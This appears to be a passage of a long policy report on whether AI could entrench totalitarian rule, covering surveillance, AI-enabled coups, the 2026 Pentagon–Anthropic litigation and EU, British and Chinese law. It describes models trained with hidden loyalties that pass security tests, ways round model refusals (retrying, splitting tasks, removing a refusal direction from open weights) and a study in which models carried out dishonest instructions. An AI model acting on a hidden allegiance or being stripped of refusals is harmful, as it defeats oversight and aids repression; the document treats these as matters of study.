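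Fear of a common danger could lead people to build a worldwide system voluntarily. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would follow if a future invention, such as a nuclear bomb made from simple materials, let small groups cause mass destruction. He argued that only much stronger preventive policing and global government might then avert disaster. He sketched an extreme case in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and programs search the recordings for signs of danger. Some readers take the paper as a call for a global surveillance state, which 80,000 Hours considers a mistake because the argument is conditional on such an invention. Bostrom also acknowledged that such surveillance could protect despots.

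Whoever captured such a system would only have to make the programs search for something else, such as criticism instead of bomb-making. False alarms would burden them, as they burden any search of a whole population. Even one wrong flag a day per 100,000 people would mean 80,000 a day worldwide.

Caplan most fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could become the reason for a world government, which could then decay into totalitarian rule with no free country left outside. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might guard against totalitarianism better than the present arrangement. Caplan answered that any world government would probably begin democratically, and that the danger is what it could become. 80,000 Hours accepts the risk but thinks strong international institutions may still be necessary to guard against other catastrophes. It therefore matters who judges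 whether a danger is grave enough. *Democratising Risk*, a chapter on the study of human extinction, urges researchers to state the moral and factual assumptions in their risk analyses and to make such judgements more democratic.

The last route requires no plan. For example, one country's program might flag a traveller as suspicious, a neighbour's border system might refuse entry because of the flag, and the first program might then count the refusal as further evidence. No person would have made the decision, and each government could blame the other's software. Officials already approve some machine suggestions almost automatically, as Israeli analysts reportedly did with targets picked by Lavender. Harari fears that such networks could come to run much of public life in ways that no official understands.

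The result would probably not be totalitarian, since a network of programs with different purposes is not designed to control what people believe. It could still shut people out of travel, work and banking across many countries, with nobody able to correct it. The network could become totalitarian only if someone took it over or an AI system pursued a single goal across all of it.

### What "very long" means in numbers

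The length of a regime's rule depends on its chance of collapsing in each year. If that chance is p every year, the chance of lasting t years is

S(t) = (1 − p)^t

and the average lifetime is about 1/p years. The table starts from 2 per cent, the rough historical rate.

| Chance of collapse per year | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
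| 2% | 36% | 13% | 2 in a billion | practically zero |
| 0.2% | 90% | 82% | 13.5% | 2 in a billion |
| 0.02% | 99% | 98% | 82% | 13.5% |

At the historical rate of collapse, a regime has about one chance in eight of lasting a century. If AI cut the yearly risk of collapse to a tenth of the historical rate, the regime would probably last longer than a human lifetime and would have a real chance of lasting 1,000 years. It would still almost certainly fall within 10,000 years.

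The claim that a regime could last forever is much stronger, because with any fixed yearly risk of collapse, however small, its chance of survival shrinks towards zero. It can last forever only if the risk keeps falling. Suppose the risk starts at 0.2 per cent a year and halves every century. The total future risk is then finite, and the regime has about a 67 per cent chance of never falling. This is the situation Finnveden and colleagues have in mind, in which the institution gets better at protecting itself and nothing outside it can grow strong enough to threaten it. Totalitarian regimes have instead tended to become more vulnerable over time, as their founders died and their successors lost their belief.

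Uncertainty about a regime's yearly risk of ending makes very long rule more likely than a middle estimate of that risk suggests. Suppose a new regime's yearly risk is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 0.2 per cent. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is the average of its chances under the two risks, which is nearly 7 per cent, almost all of it from the lower risk. Using the average risk of 1.1 per cent instead would wrongly give about 1 chance in 64,000. A modest chance that AI will stabilise totalitarian rule is therefore worth taking seriously, even for someone who thinks it probably will not.

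### Two estimates of the probability

Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years, and then last a thousand years or more, at 5 per cent. This was his personal judgement, and he described the process as guesswork. His estimate falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. Genetic screening for personality changes the estimate much less, to 3 per cent if parents control the technology and 10 per cent if governments regulate it heavily. His figures imply at most a one-in-five chance that the number of countries will fall to one, since 25 per cent of anything larger would exceed his total of 5 per cent.

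80,000 Hours makes a simpler calculation for roughly the next century:

- a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule technically possible;
- a 25 per cent chance that some leader or group then tries it;
- a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds.

Multiplying these gives about 0.3 per cent, or 1 in 320. Unlike Caplan's estimate, this one includes a regime that entrenches itself in one large country, and it covers one century rather than ten. If the same risk applied in each of ten centuries, it would add up to about 3 per cent, which is surprisingly close to Caplan's figure given how little data either estimate is based on.

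The three numbers are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the last one. Changing the chance of success from 5 to 50 per cent would raise the total to about 3 per cent for this century alone. 80,000 Hours says it chose a low figure partly because it expects the rest of the world to strongly resist such an attempt, so anyone who relaxes because of the estimate is relying on others to resist.

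## Officials, companies and AI models that can refuse

A ruler who wants to jail 10,000 critics needs clerks to find them, police to arrest them, judges to sentence them and guards to hold them. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly or warn the target. AI could replace some of them, but it also involves the company that makes the model, which can refuse too.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991 eight senior Soviet officials declared a state of emergency after confining Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. The group included the head of the KGB and the defence and interior ministers, so it formally commanded nearly every Soviet armed unit. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, held out in the Russian parliament building in Moscow, and tens of thousands of people gathered to protect him.

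The plotters planned to storm the building in the early hours of 21 August. Commanders of Alpha, a KGB special forces unit, judged that an assault would kill a great many people and refused to lead it. Other units also held back. The defence minister withdrew the troops that day, and the coup collapsed.

Conscience was probably not the only reason Soviet officers held back during the August 1991 coup. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup mostly want to end up on the same side as other officers. The plotters had looked nervous on television, and the state news had shown Yeltsin standing on a tank, so a commander could expect others to hold back. Much of the evidence also comes from the officers themselves, who later had good reason to stress their scruples. Whatever the officers' motives, the plotters could not act without their cooperation.

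An order is more likely to succeed when it needs fewer people. If an order needs n people, each independently refuses with probability q, and one refusal is enough to stop it, the order succeeds with probability (1 − q)^n. If q is 1 per cent, an order that needs 100 people succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and one that needs five succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Real refusals are not independent, because people copy one another, and a commander can often replace one person who refuses.

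People also obey terrible orders. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion ordered his men to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, but said that those who did not feel up to it could step aside. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 did so at once, according to the historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992). The need for human cooperation limits repression, but it gives a despised minority only weak protection, less than it gives a crowd of the soldiers' own neighbours.

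### A coup that needs few people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this limit, even in an established democracy. They have in mind systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They describe three ways in which such systems could help a small group, or one person, to take power:

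- **Open loyalty.** A head of government or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** People inside an AI company train a hidden allegiance into a model, which passes its security tests and acts on the allegiance after the army has installed it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to out-plan and out-hack everyone else.

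A coup would not require a fully automated army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. A leader already in office could use the same means to stay in power.

One objection is that no army has a force like this. Today's drones need people to fuel, arm, repair and launch them, and a language model cannot physically control a street. The argument is about future systems, so there is no past case to test it against. A second objection is that the people whom the machines would replace, such as generals and members of parliament, can insist that several people approve an order, and they have strong reasons to do so. The usual reply is that replacement can happen in small steps that each look like a sensible saving, so there may be no single moment when anyone has to object.

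Machines might also be better than people at refusing. If developers trained every military model to reject plainly illegal orders, fear and group loyalty would not change the models' behaviour. That protection depends on who controls the training, so Davidson and colleagues want outside audits for hidden loyalties, several parties with access to the strongest models, and governments that buy critical systems from more than one supplier. Using several suppliers makes it harder for one company to seize control, but it also makes it easier for a government to get round a company that refuses.

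### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers keeps more control over how its product is used than a firm that sells cameras. It can monitor customers' use, close their accounts and write limits into its contracts. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to make one supplier give up such limits.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the facts that neither side disputes. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms for military work allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. These limits were only contractual,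 because once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not see what users typed, change the model or switch it off.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. Dario Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

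Anthropic and the Pentagon also fell out over a military operation, after an Anthropic executive asked a software contractor about Claude's part in it. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in it.

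On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to force it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to defence.

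OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge*. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so his opinion is weak evidence about the contract. Some employees of OpenAI and Google took a different view from their employers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief for Anthropic that they signed in a personal capacity.

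The Pentagon's formal letter came on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the label, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on wording.

### Two laws, two courts

Different courts review the two laws Hegseth had used, so Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the label under the first law, along with the wider bans. The government then removed that label and let its staff and contractors keep using Claude, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026).

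On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the label under the second law. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm that money could not repair, but they gave one company's losses less weight than the danger of courts managing how the military gets its AI during the war with Iran. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair procedure, and that the label did not meet the law's requirements. The government had dropped its earlier claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle through a hidden route into the system, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin traced the government's remaining distrust to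 Anthropic's statements in the press, and noted that the Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret clearance with the same usage limits in place. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had breached the separation of powers.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The law behind the designation covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, that this is deliberate manipulation, and that the company's motives, which he called noble, make no difference. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in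 Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Ruling | Label unlawful, 27 August | Label lawful, 25 September |

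Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that both rulings can stand because the laws are worded differently. Lin's order still protects Anthropic from the wider bans, while the Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and from work contractors do for it. However, the courts drew opposite conclusions about the motive from the same events, and the difference in wording cannot explain that.

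Neither case is over. The government's appeal against Lin's March order was still open in October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). In Washington, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that under the ruling, a law aimed at hostile foreigners could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and it was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

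### Who should decide what is lawful

The Pentagon's best argument, which applies whether or not mass surveillance is wise, is that a company should not be able to forbid something the law allows. Voters elect a president and a Congress, Congress writes the laws, and courts apply them, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. A company that could overrule the law in this way would hold a share of public power without answering to the public, and it could use that power next time to block an operation that most voters support. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting a veto over military operations. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to phone for permission whenever it needed an exception.

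There is also a practical argument that commanders need to know a tool will work. Katsas warned that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Thayer (2026) makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank that supports the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

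These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but much weaker reasons for barring every military contractor from any dealings with Anthropic, which is the part that Lin struck down. The unpredictability argument also applies to other companies' models, since the government concedes that Claude is no riskier than similar models. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael still called the company a supply chain risk on 20 November and said its terms ruled out weapons development. RedState, which is sympathetic to the Pentagon, says that Anthropic allows weapons development and excludes only the two disputed uses.

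The word "lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because government lawyers are usually the first to decide what it covers, often in secret. The NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years before an appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it. Congress could settle what AI surveillance the law allows, and the dispute has prompted bills on the subject. Until it does, a supplier's conditions may be one of the few limits, and they are fragile. Anthropic gave up most of its conditions in negotiation, and the Pentagon found another supplier the same day.

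Refusing has also become more expensive, and the next supplier to consider it will know this. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about being associated with it. Trade associations said their members feared the same treatment.

### Can a model refuse?

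Anthropic's contract limits depended on the Pentagon's willingness to keep them, but refusals that a developer trains into a model stay with it even when it runs on a customer's own computers. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which sets out how the model should behave, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It says that Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The document states what the company wants, and it doesn't cover every specialised model.

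Few public tests give models repressive requests directly. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment in which people and language models reported die rolls or income on someone else's behalf, sometimes with instructions to cheat. The models were much more likely than the people to carry out fully dishonest instructions, though they cheated less when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. Lying about a die roll is far less serious than helping to jail a dissident, and developers train models harder against serious harms, but the result is a reason not to assume that a machine will refuse where a person would.

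Even a model that refuses at first can give way, as Claude did with the police academy student. A user can ask again in a new conversation, where the model does not remember refusing unless the developer has given it a memory. If a model refuses a request 90 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The company can close the account after a few attempts, but only if it can see them, which Anthropic could not do on the Pentagon's systems. A user can also split the work into ordinary tasks, such as translating a message, sorting posts by topic or matching a name to an address, and a model given only one of them has no reason to refuse.

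Stricter training would catch more of these requests but would also block more legitimate work, which worries the Pentagon. In a small example from 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from disease researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. According to Lin's order, Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem.

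### Models that anyone can download

A government that wants no refusals can use an open-weight model and remove them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed how little work this takes. As a model reads a request, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction r. They then removed that direction from every list h that the model computed:

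h′ = h − (h · r) r

If h were (3, 4) and r were (1, 0), h′ would be (0, 4), so the information in the first number is lost and the second number is unchanged. Removing that information largely stopped refusals in all 13 open models tested, with little damage to their other abilities. The method requires access to the model's files, so it doesn't work on a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

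Open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, but not by much. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that they trailed by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, most of them open-weight, had trailed the most advanced American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Both estimates are based on benchmark scores and predate the newest models on either side.

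A supplier's refusal therefore mainly delays work that needs the best models, such as finding new ways to break into encrypted phones. Small, cheap models can already read and sort messages, and Anthropic's ban did not stop the Malian platform, which runs on local models. A government that runs its own models still needs engineers, who can also refuse, though there are far fewer of them than there were Stasi officers.

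## Bans and exceptions in the EU, Britain and China

A company that refuses to help with surveillance can change its mind, and the government can often buy from someone else. A law can bind the police whoever supplies them, if someone outside the police can enforce it. The European Union (EU) has banned some uses of AI. Britain has no law specifically on police face recognition and relies on general laws, police policies and judges. China closely restricts what companies may do with people's faces but leaves its police much freer.

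### What the EU bans

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in the member states. It bans a short list of practices, sets duties for "high-risk" systems and leaves most other AI alone. RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices* reproduces the original list from Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025. Several of the bans cover methods described in earlier sections.

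**Social scoring.** Nobody may use AI to rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. A city that kept residents off trains because of unpaid library fines would probably break this rule. A welfare office that scored applications by assets and past addresses, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, probably would not, because the data relate to the decision.

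**Crime prediction.** Police may not use AI to assess a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. They may use it to support a human judgement that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. A force could argue that a program no longer relies solely on profiling if it adds one old arrest to a personality profile. The ban does not cover predictions about places, such as streets where burglaries are likely.

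**Scraping.** Nobody may use AI to build or expand a face recognition database by untargeted collection of pictures from the internet or security cameras. The American company Clearview AI built its database this way and sold access to police forces. The ban does not cover photographs that governments already hold, such as the passport pictures that Moscow's Sfera system uses.

The EU AI Act bans using biometric data to infer an individual's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation. The ban seems to cover programs like China's "Uyghur detection", but it exempts "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", and it is unclear how far that exemption reaches.

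These bans apply only to AI. Recital 12, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Much of the Xinjiang platform seems to work that way, for example when it flags a household for using too much electricity. Similar software used by a European police force might therefore fall entirely outside the Act, although data-protection and human-rights law would still apply.

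### Live face recognition by police

Article 5 also bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance from their bodies, usually their faces, without their taking part. Police may still use it where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
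- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find a suspect in a listed serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A force that wants to use one of these exceptions has to go through several steps.

1. The member state passes a law that allows such use. It may allow less than the Act does, or nothing.
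2. The police assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database.
3. They ask a court or an independent authority for permission, which must limit the time, the area and the people sought.
4. They use the system only to confirm the identity of the people they are looking for, and take no harmful decision on its output alone.
5. They report each use to two regulators, which send yearly figures to the European Commission.

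In an emergency, the police can start before they have permission, as long as they request it within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop and delete all the data. By then a demonstration would usually be over, and deleting the data would not reverse any arrests.

These rules allow much less than British practice. Using a van to look for everyone wanted by the courts, including shoplifters, would break them. But the ban covers only live use, so police who film a crowd and search the recording a week later are using a system classed as high-risk rather than banned.

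Danish police are not bound by the EU's rules on police use of live identification, biometric sorting and individual crime prediction, and Irish police are only partly bound, because both countries have opt-outs from EU police cooperation. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, these three rules rest on the EU's power over data protection, while its other bans rest on its power over the internal market.

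### The national-security exemption

Article 2 exempts AI systems from the Act when they are used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* says the exemption covers private as well as public bodies, so a contractor working for a spy agency is exempt too. The exemption also applies when an agency takes a system sold for civilian or police work and uses it for national security, with or without changes, according to the part of the recital reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX.

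The same camera network can therefore be illegal when the police use it and outside the Act's scope when a security service does. Much depends on what counts as national security, and the government is the first to decide that.

Other law limits the AI Act's exemption for national security. Vogiatzoglou, in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, explains that EU rules apply again when a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law regulates. The EU's Court of Justice can therefore review an order that makes phone companies hand over location records. An agency that uses only its own cameras and computers avoids that review but must still respect the European Convention on Human Rights.

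### Later dates for high-risk systems

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Omnibus. It left the bans described above unchanged and added two more, on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026.

The larger change for state surveillance is a delay to the rules that require makers and users of high-risk AI systems to manage risks, keep records and put people in charge of oversight. The rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include AI for law enforcement according to the National Law Review, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU said it delayed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

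The rules on police searches of recorded footage are among those delayed by 16 months. Article 26 will require police to get permission from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours for most such searches, and will forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime or threat.

Some systems have even longer to comply. A company that sold one unit of a model before the new date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties. If the system is intended for public authorities, its makers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A police force could therefore buy an older design in 2029 and use it for a year before the duties applied.

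### Who enforces the bans on the state

National regulators enforce the Act against national public bodies. For police systems, member states must give this role to their data-protection authority or to one with similar independence. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of some systems built on large general-purpose models, but national regulators still supervise outside bodies that use those systems, such as police forces.

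The penalties are weaker for the state than for business. A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined, and how much. An equality body or other rights authority can ask the regulator for the documents it needs, but some countries were slow to appoint one.

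No regulator appears to have penalised a public body under Article 5 so far, but regulators can penalise public bodies under older data-protection law. In 2021 Sweden's privacy authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor, about 250,000 euros, because officers had used Clearview without a legal basis.

An early test of political will came in March 2025, when Hungary's parliament banned events such as Budapest Pride and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Campaigners said this broke the AI Act. The answer depended largely on whether matching photographs at a forensic institute soon after the event would count as "real-time" use. More than 100,000 people marched anyway on 28 June, and the police later said they would take no action against the marchers. The size of the crowd seems to have protected them before any regulator acted.

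### Glukhin v. Russia

The European Court of Human Rights applies the European Convention on Human Rights in the 46 countries of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has also drawn up a treaty on AI. The court's first judgment on face recognition was *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), according to Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez's *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*.

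On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the ride on the messaging app Telegram. The pictures did not give his name, but police identified him in less than two days. A week after the ride they arrested him at a metro station, and he said officers told him the cameras had recognised him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros. A lone protester in Russia needs no permission, but the court held that the figure was a "quickly (de)assembled object", which required notice to the authorities.

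Glukhin could not prove that police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The judges accepted his claim for three reasons. Police had identified him very quickly and offered no other explanation. The government did not deny using the technology when asked directly. It also defended the arrest by citing the decree that put identifying cameras in the metro. This reasoning matters for other cases because a state could otherwise defeat such complaints by keeping no records.

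The judges then asked whether the use was "necessary in a democratic society". They held that identifying someone from stored pictures needs strong justification, and that live recognition needs the strongest. Glukhin's data also revealed his political opinions, which get extra protection. Yet his offence was minor, and he had not blocked anyone or damaged anything. The Court unanimously found that Russia had violated his right to private life and his freedom of expression, and awarded him 9,800 euros plus costs.

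The judgment did little for him in practice and matters more for the states still in the Convention. Russia had stopped answering the Court in March 2022 and left the Convention that September, and a law it passed that year bars it from carrying out later judgments.

Lawyers can read *Glukhin v. Russia* narrowly or broadly. Cocito (2024) takes it to mean that blanket use of face recognition against protesters violates rights unless a state has detailed rules and adequate safeguards. The Court expressed "strong doubts" about Russia's vague law and declined to judge the technology in general. But it decided the case on necessity, so better rules would not have justified this arrest. A state with excellent procedures should still lose if it uses live face recognition to find a peaceful protester who failed to file a form.

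### Police face recognition in Britain

British police rely on their general powers to prevent crime. The Human Rights Act, which lets people use Convention rights in British courts, limits how police use those powers, as do data-protection and equality law, national guidance and each force's own policy.

In 2018 South Wales Police scanned the face of Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, at a peaceful protest outside an arms fair in Cardiff. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the force had acted unlawfully, because its policy left officers too free to choose whom to look for and where. The court also faulted the force's checks on privacy and bias, but rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate.

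London's Metropolitan Police rewrote its facial recognition policy in September 2024, and the High Court upheld the new version in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). Thompson, a Black community worker, was passing a van near London Bridge in February 2024 when the system matched him to a picture of his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He and Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that there were no meaningful constraints on where the force could use the technology, according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*.

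The judges disagreed, finding that the policy's limits did not let individual officers act on a whim, and that crime data, not the number of passers-by, determined which places were hotspots. Under the policy, police can use live facial recognition only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests that a particular person will be present. Senior officers must authorise each use and consider whether it might discourage lawful protest. The system immediately deletes the data of people who don't match.

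The ruling was narrow. The case was about whether the policy's rules were clear enough, so the judges refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy covered and how well the system worked. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and they brought no separate claim under equality law. The force sets the rules and can change them without a vote in Parliament. Page, in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, calls the case the second major challenge of its kind in England and Wales. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported on the day of the ruling that an appeal was planned.

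The government has accepted that a dedicated law may be needed, and in December 2025 the Home Office, the interior ministry, began a public consultation on one. In January 2026 it announced plans to increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50, so the equipment is likely to spread before Parliament decides the rules.

### Britain's intelligence agencies

The London policy governs only open use by the police. MI5 (domestic security), MI6 (foreign intelligence) and GCHQ (communications intelligence) work under other laws. Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018 gives people a right not to face a significant decision made by a computer alone, but lets the agencies set aside that right and most other data-protection duties when national security requires it. The agencies are outside the Freedom of Information Act, so nobody can use it to ask them which AI systems they run.

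The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 controls how Britain's intelligence agencies collect data. For the most intrusive powers, such as intercepting communications in bulk, a minister signs a warrant and a senior judge must approve it. A 2024 amendment created a lighter procedure for large datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy, such as material already published online. Ministers argued that the agencies needed such data to train machine-learning tools. The law regulates data collection much more closely than what a program may infer from the data.

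Courts have found flaws in this oversight. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's earlier system of bulk interception did not require independent approval before interception began, though the court did not forbid bulk interception itself. In 2023 the tribunal that hears complaints against the agencies found that MI5 had kept some data unlawfully for years. Although both rulings came long after the conduct they condemned, the agencies did not control the judges who made them.

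### China's privacy law and face recognition rules

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, resembles European data-protection law in many respects. A company needs a specific purpose and separate consent to process someone's facial data, and can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of a year's turnover.

Authorities do enforce these rules against businesses. In 2022 the internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan, or 1.2 billion dollars, partly for illegally collecting passengers' face data. Before the law took effect, a court in Hangzhou had ordered a wildlife park to delete the face data of a law professor who objected to its entry gates.

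China's Measures for the Security Management of the Application of Facial Recognition Technology took effect on 1 June 2025. They require companies to offer another way of proving identity where one would serve the same purpose, and ban face recognition equipment in private spaces such as hotel rooms and changing rooms. An organisation that stores facial data on at least 100,000 people must register with the regulator.

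For cameras in public places, both the law and the measures instead require that the equipment be necessary for "public security" and have visible signs. Police don't need anyone's consent, and no court has to approve a search. The privacy law limits state bodies to the processing their legal duties require, but they don't have to tell people about it if doing so would interfere with those duties. Regulations on public video systems, in force since April 2025, let police and state-security bodies obtain footage for their work.

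If a state body breaks the privacy law, its superiors or the responsible regulator can order it to correct the fault and discipline the officials. This can work when the public notices, as it did when Zhengzhou punished officials for misusing health codes. But the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, also helped write the face recognition measures. China's courts are under the Communist Party's leadership, and nobody there can take a case to an outside court such as the European Court of Human Rights, which heard the Glukhin case.

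### One march under three sets of rules

Suppose 10,000 people march peacefully through a city against a new tax without telling the authorities beforehand. The police want to find a murder suspect who is likely to be there. They also want live alerts for 200 people who organised earlier marches and are not suspected of any crime. A week later, they want to identify everyone who carried a certain banner.

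| What the police want | EU | Britain (London's policy) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the murder suspect live | Possible if national law allows it and a court or independent authority approves | Possible if senior officers approve | Possible |
| Spot the 200 organisers live | Banned | Probably not allowed, but the force writes the rules | Possible |
| Name the banner-carriers from recordings | Not banned by Article 5, but data-protection law demands strict necessity | Outside the live policy; data-protection and human-rights law apply | Possible |

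The search for the murder suspect still scans all 10,000 marchers. If the system wrongly flagged one face in 1,000, officers would stop about ten innocent people to find one man. A European judge could refuse the search for that reason, or limit it to one street. In London, the police force that runs the search also decides whether it is proportionate.

The organisers are safest in the EU as long as only the police are looking for them. If the government declared them a threat to national security and handed control of the cameras to its security service, the AI Act would no longer apply. They could still rely on the Glukhin judgment, but Glukhin waited nearly four years for it. In Britain, Convention rights would probably protect the organisers too, though the courts in Bridges and in Thompson and Carlo did not decide whether police may put peaceful protesters on a watchlist.

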